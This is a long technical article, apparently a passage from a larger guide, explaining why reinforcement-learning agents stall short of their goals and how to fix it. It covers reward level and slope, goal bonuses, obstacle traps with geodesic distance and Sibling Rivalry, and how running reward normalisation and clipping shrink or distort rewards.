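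In tasks of this kind, fewer than 1 percent of the labelled examples have a reward other than 0. Many of the 50 numbers have nothing to do with the goal, but some match the few rewarded examples by chance, so the fit gives them weight, which adds noise to the estimated reward. Over the last five metres of the failed episode, the estimate rose and fell with no clear upward trend, and once dropped almost to 0.

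Nakshbandi and colleagues added a penalty during the encoder's training that concentrates each description in a few of the 50 numbers. On the same task, the estimated reward then rose steadily over the last five metres and the robot reached the goal. The estimate also followed the straight-line distance to the goal more closely in most of the mazes. More labelled examples did not close the gap between the two encoders, so the encoder seems to be the cause.

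One result fits this explanation less well. In the large mazes where the training data consisted of full journeys, the estimate did not follow distance significantly better in statistical terms, but success still rose from 57.2 to 70.6 percent, about as much as in the other mazes. The penalty may help in some other way too, or straight-line distance may be a poor measure of a useful reward in a maze.

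When the reward is learned, changing the distance formula has no effect. The first step is to plot the estimated reward against distance to the goal, using states from the stalled episodes. If the plot is flat over the last few metres, the options are to retrain the reward model or add a hand-written term near the goal.

### Repairing the level and the slope

When the closeness reward is negative, the simplest fix is to end the episode on success, since finishing then stops the penalties. Hao does this with a robot arm, ending each episode within 0.03 m of the goal. Because the distance term is −d, the arm would prefer finishing to hovering even without its goal bonus. Hao includes the bonus to make success explicit and to offset the extra penalties from detours round the pillars. When the closeness reward is positive, ending the episode cuts off future reward, so it also requires a bonus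 above the threshold or a lower reward level.

If the episode has to continue after arrival, the code should give the bonus only once. A corridor agent that could collect a bonus of 10 on every entry would do best by repeatedly stepping in and out of the goal, for a total of about 500. *ZeroVLN* (2026), a system in which robots navigate by following instructions, prevents this with a marker that stays set after the agent leaves the goal region. Including such a marker in the agent's observations is sensible, because otherwise two situations that look identical to the agent can bring different rewards.

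Rewards that continue after arrival can distort behaviour in other ways. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a robot had to carry objects and set them down precisely. A reward for precision at every step made it rush to the goal to collect the reward for longer, so it placed the objects less accurately. The designers replaced this reward with one for progress. They also had to withhold the reward for returning to a resting posture whenever the object was out of place, because the robot could otherwise knock it aside on the way back and still be rewarded.

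A step cost lowers the reward by the same amount everywhere, but it has to be about as large as the reward it is meant to offset. In the corridor with a reward of e^(−d) and a bonus of 10, a cost of 0.01 per step lowers the value of hovering from 74 to 73. The cost has to exceed 0.64 for finishing to have a higher value than hovering. At that cost, though, walking the whole corridor and finishing has a return of about −33, so an agent that can crash at the start will prefer to crash unless the penalty for it is above 32.

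Results from *Dejavu* (2025) suggest that penalties for idling may mainly affect speed. The system rewards a robot for matching what it saw in similar successful attempts. Because the robot could find a pose that looks right and then collect reward by "vibrating in place", the reward includes terms that discourage standing still. Without these terms, the robot succeeded about as often but took noticeably longer.

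If the reward has the right level but is too flat near the goal, a second, narrower closeness term can help. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, a lesson for users of its robot simulator, combines a penalty for the distance d with the reward 1 − tanh(d/s). Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and s sets how close the agent has to be before the term changes much. According to the lesson, the second term is steeper than a linear one close to the target. With equal weights, this is true only if s is below 1, because the size of the slope at the target is 1/s for the tanh term and 1 for the linear one.

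The width s should match the distance at which the agent stalls. With s = 0.2 m, the new term adds 0.144 to the 0.1 that the agent gains from −d when it moves from 0.3 m to 0.2 m. With s = 0.05 m, the new term adds only 0.0007, because it is nearly flat at 0.3 m.

This repair can also make the agent hover again, because the new term is positive. At a weight of 1, the total reward at 0.3 m stays negative, but at a weight of 5 it rises to about 0.17 per step, which gives hovering a return of about 17. Using −tanh(d/s) instead gives the same slope with a term that is never positive.

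### Sixty policies that press buttons

In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) tested bonuses and distance terms separately on a task where getting close is not enough. They trained 60 policies, each for 35 million steps, to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display showed one of four colours, and the agent had four seconds to press the matching button with enough force. For the main comparison, they tested 35 of the policies on 50 presses each.

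The reward had up to three parts: a bonus, usually 8, for the correct press, a penalty for the distance between the index finger and the surface of the button, and a penalty for effort. The distance penalty was the absolute distance, the squared distance, or (1 − e^(−10d))/10, an exponential form that levels off at 0.1. The effort penalty used one of four formulas, and some policies had no effort penalty.

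Every policy without the bonus failed. The agents usually found the right button and moved towards it, but then touched it from the side or stopped just below it. Policies with a bonus but no distance cost did little better, and none succeeded in more than 25 percent of presses. Without an effort cost, these agents reliably reached only one of the four buttons, the green one, and made undirected movements for the others. With an effort cost, they did not move at all. Raising the bonus to 50 made no real difference. Most policies with both a bonus and a distance cost learned the task.

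Selder and colleagues explain the side contact as a suboptimal strategy, since it minimises the distance cost but does not end the episode early. This explanation may be incomplete. A finger resting against the button's side already touches its surface, so the distance cost there should be close to 0. Without an effort cost, the agent gains almost nothing by finishing, and a successful press immediately brings up the next target, which adds a new distance cost. If so, hovering is about as good as pressing, and changing the slope of the distance cost would not help, because distance does not measure force.

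The three distance functions also led to different behaviour. With no effort cost, agents trained on the squared or exponential form often pressed the red button with the lower part of the finger, near the back of the hand, and needed several attempts. Those trained on the absolute distance mostly used the fingertip. The difference was larger with an effort formula that penalises rapid changes in joint torque. Agents trained on the absolute distance pressed all four buttons, while those trained on the other two forms stayed at the lower two.

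Selder and colleagues suspect that the absolute distance gave "just enough" incentive to start moving. The formulas support this. Reaching a button 20 cm away raises the reward by 0.2 per step with the absolute distance, 0.086 with the exponential form and 0.04 with the squared one. A moderate effort penalty can cancel the smaller gains.

### How large the bonus had to be

A larger study by the same team, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), covers more tasks and comes with 517 released policies. In the first study, the team trained only one policy for almost every setting. For the button task in the larger study, they began with seven random seeds per setting, then reduced this to three for policies without a bonus and one for policies without a distance cost.

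On the button task, agents given a bonus of 0 or 0.25 usually approached the button without pressing it. With bonuses of 0.5 and above, they succeeded in 100 percent of presses, except under the effort formula that penalises torque changes. This low threshold fits the hovering calculation, since an agent whose finger touches the button incurs almost no penalty for staying there, and the bonus mainly has to offset the effort of pressing and the move to the next target.

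Larger bonuses slowed learning, though they did not reduce success when there was no effort cost. Training converged after 12 million steps with a bonus of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold and choose a bonus moderately above it.

In the first study, the exponential distance function had the highest success rates in most conditions. In the larger study, which used more seeds, the absolute distance did best for every effort formula, with success rates of at least 96 percent. Agents with the squared distance were considerably slower than the others even when they succeeded.

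In a second task, the agent had to keep its fingertip inside a floating sphere for half a second. Agents trained with only a distance cost often hovered near the sphere's boundary and succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of trials. Adding the bonus raised the success rate to at least 90 percent when there was no effort cost. Without the bonus, agents trained with a squared distance cost and any of the effort formulas tended to stop short of the sphere, as one would expect when the slope of the distance cost fades near the target and the effort cost stays the same.

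The results were different when the agent had to follow a moving sphere for ten seconds. It received the bonus at every step it spent inside the sphere, and nothing it did ended the episode. A bonus of 8 made tracking worse than no bonus, while values between 0.125 and 1 worked well. Selder and colleagues recommend a small bonus when the agent can collect it repeatedly. When earning the bonus ends the trial, they recommend raising it if the agent reaches the target without completing the task, and lowering it if training takes too long.

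They then tried this advice on two new tasks. In a typing task, where pressing the right key ended the episode, they chose a bonus of 30. The agent got at most 10 percent of characters wrong after two million steps. With only the bonus or only the distance cost, the error rate was above 75 percent. The distance-only agent sometimes tried to press the keys from below.

In the other task, the agent used a joystick to park a toy car, and the episode continued after the car had reached its space. The agent succeeded in all ten test episodes when the reward combined distance costs with a bonus of 1 per step. It succeeded in 40 percent of episodes with only the distance costs and in none with only the bonus.

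## Checking whether an obstacle blocks the direct line to the goal

When a wall blocks the direct line to the goal, an agent can stall even though reaching the goal would bring far more reward than hovering. A larger goal bonus doesn't help, because it only changes the return of attempts that reach the goal, and none of the agent's attempts do.

Suppose an agent moves 0.1 m at a time, forwards, backwards or sideways. It has walked into a U-shaped wall and reached the closed end, which is on the side nearest the goal. The goal is 1 m away in a straight line, but to reach it the agent has to walk 2 m back to the opening, 1 m sideways, 3 m forward along the outside of the wall, and 1 m sideways to the goal.

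| Position | Steps taken | Straight-line distance | Shortest path left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed end of the U | 0 | 1.00 m | 7 m |
| Opening | 20 | 3.00 m | 5 m |
| Outside, beside the opening | 30 | 3.16 m | 4 m |
| Outside, beside the closed end | 50 | 1.41 m | 2 m |
| Outside, level with the goal | 60 | 1.00 m | 1 m |
| Edge of the success radius | 68 | 0.20 m | 0.2 m |

Each of the first 30 steps increases the agent's straight-line distance to the goal. The agent does not get closer than it was at the closed end until step 61.

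With the closeness reward −d and γ = 0.99, staying at the closed end gives a return of −100. The detour gives −99.7, or about −49 with a bonus of 100 on arrival. Finishing is clearly better with the bonus, but the agent learns from the attempts it actually makes. Taking one step away from the closed end and back lowers its return by 0.1, and walking to the opening and back without finding the way round lowers it by about 33. Neither attempt reaches the goal, so these losses are the same whether the bonus is 100 or 10,000.

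The agent is also unlikely to get out by chance. If it moves at random along the middle of the U, it needs 420 steps on average to get from the closed end to the opening. But the distance reward teaches it early in training to prefer the goal's direction, and even a slight preference is enough to trap it. If it moves toward the goal 60% of the time, it needs about 50,000 steps on average to get out, and at 70% it needs about 100 million.

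### Comparing two distances in the stalled episodes

One can check for this problem by comparing how the recorded straight-line and geodesic distances changed over each stalled episode. An agent that starts halfway down the U and walks to the closed end reduces its straight-line distance to the goal from 2 m to 1 m, but its shortest path grows from 6 m to 7 m. If many stalled episodes show this pattern, an obstacle is the likely cause.

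In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared straight-line and shortest-path progress for AirDreamer, an earlier drone-navigation agent whose reward includes straight-line progress. Three trained copies ran out of time in 527 test flights, and in 482 of these the drone circled or went back and forth over ground it had already covered. In 53.1 percent of the time-outs, the drone had reduced its straight-line distance to the goal by more than a fifth but its shortest-path distance by less than a fifth.

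Another check is to group success rates by detour ratio, the length of the shortest path divided by the straight-line distance. AirDreamer succeeded in 96.0 percent of flights among sparse pillars, where it had almost nothing to fly around, but in only 22.9 percent of flights with a detour ratio of 2 or more. This gap is weaker evidence against the reward, because long detours also require the drone to remember where it has been. A more direct test is to delete the wall in the simulator and run the same policy without retraining. If the agent then reaches the goal, it can manage the last metre and the obstacle was stopping it.

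### A warped track and two mazes

In most of their experiments on this problem, Trott and colleagues give the agent a single, undiscounted reward at the end of the episode. The reward is 1 if the agent is within the success radius and −d otherwise. The agent can't accumulate reward by waiting near the goal, so reaching the goal is always best.

Trott and colleagues' simplest task gives the agent five steps to move along a warped circular track. One spot on the track is closer to the goal than the points on either side of it, so the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. As training went on, the agent's final positions clustered at that spot. They call a local minimum stable if every policy that starts close enough to it converges on it with further training. More training therefore makes this kind of stall worse. When they added a hand-written bonus for ending far from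 the spot, the agent soon learned to reach the goal, but a designer has to find the spot before writing such a bonus.

They then used two mazes. The point maze, where PPO kept entering the same corridor, is a 10-by-10 layout with exactly one route between any two squares. The agent sees its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. One policy chooses a subgoal every 20 steps, and a second policy walks the robot there.

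The table shows how many of five training runs found the goal. Curiosity adds a reward for situations that a learned model predicts badly. Hindsight relabelling treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. Trott and colleagues propose Sibling Rivalry as the remedy.

| Method | Reward for the task | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Distance | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
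| Curiosity | Sparse | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hindsight relabelling | Sparse | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, with low success rates |
| Sibling Rivalry | Adjusted distance | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Agents trained with random network distillation, another curiosity method, never found the goal in the point maze. Hindsight relabelling seems to have failed because the agent learned too little about reaching the real goals from the places it reached by itself.

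Five runs are few, but the contrast between none and all in both mazes is hard to attribute to luck. The cause is less certain, because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, this reward differs from the usual ones in both timing and use of distance, and either could have caused the failures.

Distance can also mislead an agent when there is no wall. In another of Trott and colleagues' tasks, the agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid and switches cells on or off to copy a picture. The distance is the number of wrong cells. An untrained agent's switches usually increase that number, so the agent trained with PPO learned never to switch anything. In a Minecraft building task with a similar reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

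### Sibling Rivalry step by step

Sibling Rivalry finds the trap from the agent's own behaviour. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy twice from the same start, with the same goal.
2. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if it reached the goal. Otherwise, take the distance from its end point to the other attempt's end point, subtract the distance from its end point to the goal, and replace any positive result with 0.
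3. Always learn from the attempt that ended further from the goal.
4. Learn from the closer attempt only if it reached the goal, or if the two end points are within a set distance ε of each other.
5. Update the policy with PPO or a similar method once enough pairs are available.

The other attempt's end point serves as an "anti-goal", a place to avoid. Suppose one attempt in the U-shaped wall ends at the closed end. The other attempt receives −1 if it ends there too. It also receives −1 if it ends at the opening, which is 3 m from the goal and 2 m from the anti-goal. The plain distance reward would be −1 at the closed end and −3 at the opening, so the anti-goal removes the penalty for walking back to the opening. Further along the detour, the reward rises to −0.93 beside the opening, −0.41 beside the closed end and 0 level with the goal.

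The same example shows why the closer attempt has to be left out of training. When the other attempt ends at the opening, the attempt that ends at the closed end is 1 m from the goal and 2 m from its own anti-goal, so it receives 0, the highest reward short of success. Learning from it would pull the policy back to the closed end. Once both attempts regularly reach the goal, both receive 1, and the method automatically becomes an ordinary sparse reward.

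The threshold ε needs tuning. Trott and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 in the point maze, which is 10 units wide. At low values the agent explored too much and progressed slowly, and at high values it went back to the corridor that had trapped plain PPO. They used 5 in this maze and 10 in the ant maze. In U-shaped mazes with longer arms, fewer values worked. The method also needs complete episodes and pairs of attempts at the same goal. The paired attempts may not need exactly the same starting point, since different starts did no harm in two tests.

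### Traps in robot planning and evolved robots

Robot planners had this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. In a potential field method, imaginary forces push the robot away from obstacles and pull it toward the target, and the robot steers along their sum. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, call traps perhaps the best-known problem with the method and give the inside of a U-shaped obstacle as an example. The simple escape rules they tried tended to produce inefficient routes, so they had the software detect traps and call a global planner, which worked out a new route from the available map. They later gave up potential fields because the method also made their robot oscillate near walls and in narrow corridors.

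A potential-field robot follows the force at each moment, so it cannot choose a detour whose benefit comes later. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the return over a whole episode and can learn to take the detour, but only if it sometimes completes one during training.

Lehman and Stanley tested what happens when the search for a good policy ignores closeness to the goal. They first published the results in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and extended them in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends near the goal. One version selected networks by how close the robot finished to the goal. A second used novelty search, which scores a network by how far the robot finished from the 15 nearest end points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones.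 A third selected networks at random.

Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. On the easier map, novelty search and selection for closeness both solved the maze in all 40 runs, but novelty search took 18,274 tests on average and selection for closeness took 56,334. On the harder map, where the robot first has to move well away from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Selection for closeness succeeded in 3, which was no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

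Novelty search usually failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, because a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. It solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference. Sibling Rivalry keeps the distance to the goal in its formula, so it doesn't reward wandering off in a random direction in the same way. These experiments used evolution rather than PPO, so the counts don't predict how often a PPO agent would get stuck, but the experiments do show that the distance measure can be at fault rather than the learning algorithm.

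### Measuring distance along the path

The most direct fix is to replace straight-line distance with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path to the goal around obstacles. In the U-shaped wall, each step of the detour shortens this path by 0.1 m, so a reward based on its length improves from the agent's first step back.

On a grid, one can compute this distance with a breadth-first search that starts at the goal:

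1. Give the goal's cell the number 0.
2. Give each free neighbouring cell the number 1, each of their free neighbours that has no number yet the number 2, and so on.
3. Never number a cell that contains an obstacle.
4. Multiply each number by the width of a cell to get the distance in metres.

One search gives the distance to the goal from every reachable cell, so the reward code only has to look it up during training. Dijkstra's algorithm does the same when moves have different weights. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that when all moves have equal weight, breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, another common path-finding method, give the same shortest distances.

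The grid also has to allow for the robot's size. A robot 50 cm wide can't fit through a 30 cm gap, so a reward based on a path through that gap will lead the robot there and leave it stuck. Gao and colleagues block every cell within 0.3 m of an obstacle and give cells near walls up to three times the weight of open ones, so the shortest path keeps some clearance.

The main drawback of this repair is that the reward code needs a map, and a new search whenever the goal or an obstacle moves. A volume of 64 by 32 by 3 m contains about 6 million 10 cm cells. This is usually manageable in a simulator, because the program already stores the positions of the walls. The policy doesn't need the map as an input, and the reward doesn't have to be computed after training.

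### Drones that learned from each distance

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two distances for simulated drones. They trained the drones with PPO in 16 scenes full of trees and cylinders. Before training, they ran Dijkstra's algorithm on each scene, and during flight the reward code interpolated between grid cells to get a smooth distance. They rewarded progress, capping the size of the reward at each step. The policy received depth-camera images but not the map.

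For the test, they used eight new scenes with 50 flights in each, or 400 flights for every figure in the table.

| Target speed | Success with straight-line distance | Success with shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

The shortest-path version did better at every speed, and at 9 m/s it succeeded in 175 flights while the other version succeeded in none. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to local minima such as U-shaped traps, but the table doesn't separate stalls from crashes, and a drone at 9 m/s has little time to avoid obstacles. Adding a reward for keeping a safe distance from obstacles raised success at 5 m/s from 67.75 to 94.00 percent, which suggests that many of the remaining failures at that speed were collisions. The results are still good evidence that shortest-path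 distance trains better policies in clutter.

Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. *To the Max* (2024) found that a shortest-path reward worked better overall than a straight-line one in simulated mazes, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar found the same advantage in one of two small grid tasks.

### Rewards built from waypoints and graphs

If the designer knows a good route, a full distance map may be unnecessary. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot with a straight-line reward walked towards the goal until it pressed against the nearest wall. The designers placed ten waypoints along the known solution and rewarded progress from one to the next. A robot that has reached the third waypoint and is halfway to the fourth has a progress score of 0.35. Distances between neighbouring waypoints are still measured in a straight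 line, so there must be no wall between them, and a robot that strays far from the route gets no guidance back to it.

Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, avoid depending on one route. They scatter points throughout the free space, connect neighbouring points where the way is clear, and compute the path distance from every point to the goal. The agent earns a progress reward only when it gets closer to the goal along this graph than it has been before in the episode, so walking back and forth earns nothing after the first pass. Reaching the goal earns a much larger reward. Because the progress reward depends on the agent's shortest distance to the goal so far, they add that distance to its observations.

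The same idea works when a model writes out a whole route as a list of moves. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives up to half a point for how much of the shortest path the route has covered by its last cell, and up to another half for arriving, with more for shorter routes. If the shortest path is 20 moves, a route that ends one move short scores 0.475, a 40-move route that arrives scores 0.75, and the shortest route scores 1. A route that runs into a wall scores 0, however close it came to the goal.

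### When the agent has to make its own map

A drone exploring an unknown building can't have a complete map in advance, so Gao and colleagues compute the path distance on a map that their drone, ScanDreamer, builds as it flies. The map treats unseen areas as free. The software recomputes the distances every ten steps and whenever the drone discovers more of a wall. If a newly discovered wall blocks the planned route, the remaining distance jumps and the drone receives a penalty, so flying into a dead end and out again brings no net reward.

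This reward did not help by itself. When Gao and colleagues replaced AirDreamer's straight-line progress reward with it, average success over three training runs fell from 59.6 to 51.6 percent. Success rose to 90.3 percent only after they also gave the agent the map as an input and used it in the simulated flights the agent learns from. They suspect that without the map, the agent can't predict how a newly discovered wall will change the reward. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' drones improved without seeing a map, since the distances used in their reward came from a complete map and never changed during a flight. No experiment has separated the effect of the map input from that of the simulated flights.

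The full system, which also penalises flying in directions the camera can't see, reached 96.3 percent. Training took 5.5 hours, compared with 5.0 for AirDreamer over the same number of steps, so the extra computation was small.

A few drones still stalled after the obstacle problem was mostly solved. In the version that reached 90.3 percent, 13 of the 24 time-outs ended within 2 m of the goal. Gao and colleagues explain that the agent's learned value estimate can be higher just outside the success radius than on arrival, even though the reward is not. A version that calculated arrival directly and capped these estimates had no such stalls, although it also included height in the distance, and its near-goal handling changed how simulated flights ended.

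## Checking whether running reward normalisation has shrunk the signal

If the reward favours finishing and no obstacle blocks the way, the next thing to check is the code that rescales rewards during training. Running reward normalisation usually isn't why an agent stops short, because it divides all the rewards by the same number. Even if it turns a goal bonus of 10 into 0.02, the other rewards shrink in proportion. But some parts of a training set-up depend on the absolute size of the rewards, and the division can affect those.

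### What the code does to each reward

Running reward normalisation usually comes as a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learning algorithm. Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, has a typical one. It keeps a running sum R of past rewards, and according to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, each new reward r goes through these steps:

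1. Multiply R by γ and add r.
2. Update a running estimate of the variance of R.
3. Divide r by the standard deviation, which is the square root of that variance. A constant of 0.00000001 prevents division by zero.
4. Replace any result above 10 with 10, and any result below −10 with −10.
5. Set R to 0 if the episode has ended.

Ideally the divisor would measure the spread of returns, but returns depend on rewards that the agent has not received yet. R is a substitute that needs only past rewards. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) describes the same kind of scaling, with an estimate that covers the entire training process. The divisor therefore responds slowly to new rewards late in training.

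Gymnasium has a similar wrapper, but it does not clip the result and it treats the end of an episode differently. When an episode terminates, the single-environment version drops the old sum but carries the final reward into the next episode. After a time-out, it carries over the whole sum. The version for several environments at once clears the sum if it is set to restart a finished environment within the same step. By default, the restart happens one step later, and the wrapper carries over the same amounts as the single-environment version.

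These details can change the divisor noticeably. Suppose an agent always reaches the goal in 98 steps and its only reward is 1 on arrival. Once the estimates have settled, Stable-Baselines3 turns that 1 into almost 10, and Gymnasium turns it into about 5.5. The leftover from a time-out matters less in long episodes, since only 37 percent of it remains after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 500. In *Assert that the VecNormalize wrapper handles the new truncations correctly* (2022), an open request to check how Stable-Baselines3 treats time-outs, a maintainer guesses that it "should not matter much".

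### Why the mean stays in

Neither Gymnasium nor Stable-Baselines3 subtracts the mean when normalising rewards, although the opening line of Gymnasium's file describes the wrapper as normalising them "to a mean and standard deviation". The documentation of lagom, a smaller library, warns that subtracting the mean would alter the shape of the reward and might make results worse.

In the corridor example, subtracting the average reward could make hovering near the goal better than finishing. Suppose the reward is −d, and the agent has spent half its steps 10 m from the goal and half hovering at 0.3 m. The average reward is then −5.15. Subtracting it would change the reward for each step of hovering from −0.3 to +4.85, while the step that finishes the task would give +4.95 once and end the episode. With the original reward, finishing was better even without a bonus. After the subtraction, finishing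 would be better only with a bonus of more than 480.

Subtracting the average reward is safer in continuing tasks, which have no episodes. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested several algorithms on such tasks and found that subtracting an estimate of the average reward often improved results considerably. They also point out that this shift changes the underlying problem in episodic tasks.

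### How small the corridor's rewards become

With the reward −d and γ = 0.99, the running sum settles near −1,000 for an agent that stays at the start and near −30 for one that hovers 0.3 m from the goal. If half the recorded steps have a sum near each value, the mean is −515 and every sum lies about 485 from it, so the standard deviation is about 485. After dividing by this, a difference of 0.1 m in distance changes the reward by only 0.0002, and a goal bonus of 10 becomes 0.02.

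This case is simplified, because real sums also pass through the values in between. If the agent instead spends half of training at its starting point and the other half walking to 0.3 m and hovering there, the divisor is about 390, assuming 500-step episodes with the sum cleared after each. The signal is then still hundreds of times smaller than the designer intended.

The divisor also recovers slowly. In the simplified case, it is still 291 when 90 percent of all recorded steps have a sum near −30, and 97 when 99 percent do. An agent that did badly for its first million steps would need to train for about a hundred million steps to reach 99 percent.

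Normalisation can also make rewards larger. Gymnasium's documentation includes an example with Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. With random actions, the wrapper raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.029 to 0.278. A sparse reward grows even more. If the agent receives a reward of 1 once in 10,000 steps, the divisor in Stable-Baselines3 is about 0.01, so the reward becomes 100, which clipping then reduces to 10.

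Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that when rewards are so rare that their standard deviation is near 0, dividing by it enlarges them drastically, whatever their size.

Something similar happens at the start of training, when the estimate is based on almost no data. In the code file *reward scaling*, the variance starts at 1, but this initial value has only a ten-thousandth of the weight of one step, so the first reward almost replaces it. With a single environment, a first reward of −9.9 would become about −99.5. The effect passes within a few steps, and clipping limits the size of the scaled reward. The wrapper in lagom avoids the problem by leaving the first reward unchanged.

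### When clipping cuts the goal bonus

Unlike division, clipping can change which behaviour is best. If the standard deviation is 2 and the clip is at 10, a bonus of 100 is divided to 50 and then clipped to 10. A bonus of 20 would also become 10, so clipping removes 80 percent of the larger bonus. In the original units, no single step can count for more than 10 times the standard deviation.

For example, an agent might start each episode 0.3 m from the goal, with the closeness reward e^(−d), a bonus of 100 and a limit of 10,000 steps. Before normalisation, hovering is worth 74 and finishing 100.8, so the bonus is large enough. If the agent nearly always hovers, its running sum climbs towards 74 at the start of each episode and then barely moves, so the standard deviation is only about 5.1. Clipping then limits finishing to about 51 at most, while hovering still counts for 74 because its small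 rewards are never clipped.

In this example, the wrapper creates an incentive to hover, but only when the time limit is long. With 500 steps per episode, the sum is rising for a larger share of the time, the divisor is about 18, and finishing is worth 5.6 after division, well below the clip.

Stricter clipping limits are more dangerous. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe limits of 5 or 10 as usual in PPO code. Work on Atari games often clips each reward to between −1 and 1 without dividing it first. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, found this method hard to beat on 57 games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 points to 89 million. It would be a poor choice in the corridor, because the rewards for closeness never exceed 1 and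 would pass through unchanged, while the final reward would be cut to 1 however large its bonus.

### Why division alone usually changes little

Dividing every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, because every return shrinks by the same factor. In the corridor with the reward −d and a bonus of 10, hovering is worth −30 and finishing is worth 9.8. Dividing by 485 changes these to −0.062 and 0.020, so finishing is still better. The bonus is still 100 times as large as the reward for moving 0.1 m closer.

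For the same reason, division cannot fix a reward whose parts are out of proportion. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a competitive game in which PPO agents paint tiles and lock them. Because of a bug, agents received 0.05 for every locked tile at every remaining step, instead of once for each new lock. Locking five tiles at step 50 added 50 points over the rest of the episode, while winning added 1. Dividing the whole reward by any number would have left that ratio at 50 to 1. The fix was to give the reward only once per lock.

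PPO usually removes the overall scale a second time through advantage normalisation, which divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. For example, advantages of 0.1 and −0.1 become 1 and −1. If the rewards were 485 times smaller, the advantages would be about 0.0002 and −0.0002, and they would still become 1 and −1.

Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, similarly divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients (the rates at which the objective changes with the parameter). If all gradients become 485 times smaller, the updates stay almost the same, unless the gradients are so small that they are comparable to the constant Adam uses to prevent division by zero.

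### Where the size still matters

PPO's entropy bonus does not shrink when the rewards do. In the earlier example with an entropy weight of 0.01, dividing the rewards by 485 would cut the gap between the two actions' advantages from 0.1 to 0.0002, and the probability of stepping forward would fall to 0.505. Raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 4.85 without changing the rewards would have the same effect. Advantage normalisation prevents this by restoring the size of the gap, so the problem mainly affects set-ups that switch it off. Effort penalties that are part of the reward do not cause this problem, because they shrink by the same factor.

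Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, has a similar weakness. It adds a bonus for randomness at every step, weighted by a number called the temperature. If the temperature is fixed at 0.2, dividing rewards by 485 has the same effect as raising it to 97. Choosing between two actions with equal probability would then earn a bonus of about 67 per step in the original units, compared with a distance penalty of at most 10. Many versions adjust the temperature to keep the average randomness at a chosen target, which largely removes the dependence on scale. Hafner and colleagues consider this adjustment robust but found that it explores slowly when rewards are sparse.

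The value network is also sensitive to reward scale. A new network's outputs are more or less random, and they don't shrink with the rewards. If the outputs vary by 0.1 and the rewards by 0.0002, the first advantages mostly reflect the network's initial errors, and advantage normalisation enlarges those errors along with everything else. If the rewards are too large, the network's initial estimates are too far from the true values. When a state's true value is −1,000, a network that starts near 0 needs many updates to get there, and its estimates are badly wrong until then.

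The policy and the value network can also interfere with each other. The value network's error is squared, so making rewards 100 times larger makes its gradients about 100 times larger, while advantage normalisation keeps the policy's gradients the same. Engstrom and colleagues note that the standard PPO code limits the combined size of both gradients to 0.5. If the policy's gradient has size 0.3 and the value network's has size 0.4, their combined size is exactly 0.5. With rewards 100 times larger, the value gradient grows to 40 and the limit cuts both gradients by a factor of 80, which shrinks the policy's gradient from 0.3 to about 0.004. Adam can compensate for a steady cut if the two networks are separate, but it can't separate the two signals in parameters that the networks share. According to a comment in *reward scaling*, the purpose of the method is to balance the policy and value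 losses.

When the divisor changes during training, the correct value estimates change too, even if the agent behaves the same way. If the divisor falls from 485 to 291, the value of hovering at 0.3 m changes from −0.062 to −0.103, and the value network has to relearn every estimate. Hafner and colleagues mention this drawback of predicting quantities rescaled by running statistics. The divisor usually changes slowly late in training, so the network may be able to keep up.

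Tasks that share a divisor can also affect each other's rewards. Stable-Baselines3 keeps one divisor for all the environments it runs in parallel. Suppose half of them are the corridor from the earlier example, and half are a tabletop robot task whose running sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The shared divisor is about 429, which reduces a tabletop reward of 1 to 0.002. If the tabletop task ran on its own, that reward would stay at 1. Advantage normalisation doesn't help if a batch mixes both tasks, because the corridor's larger advantages also determine its divisor. Giving each task its own divisor solves the problem.

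### What experiments on reward scaling have found

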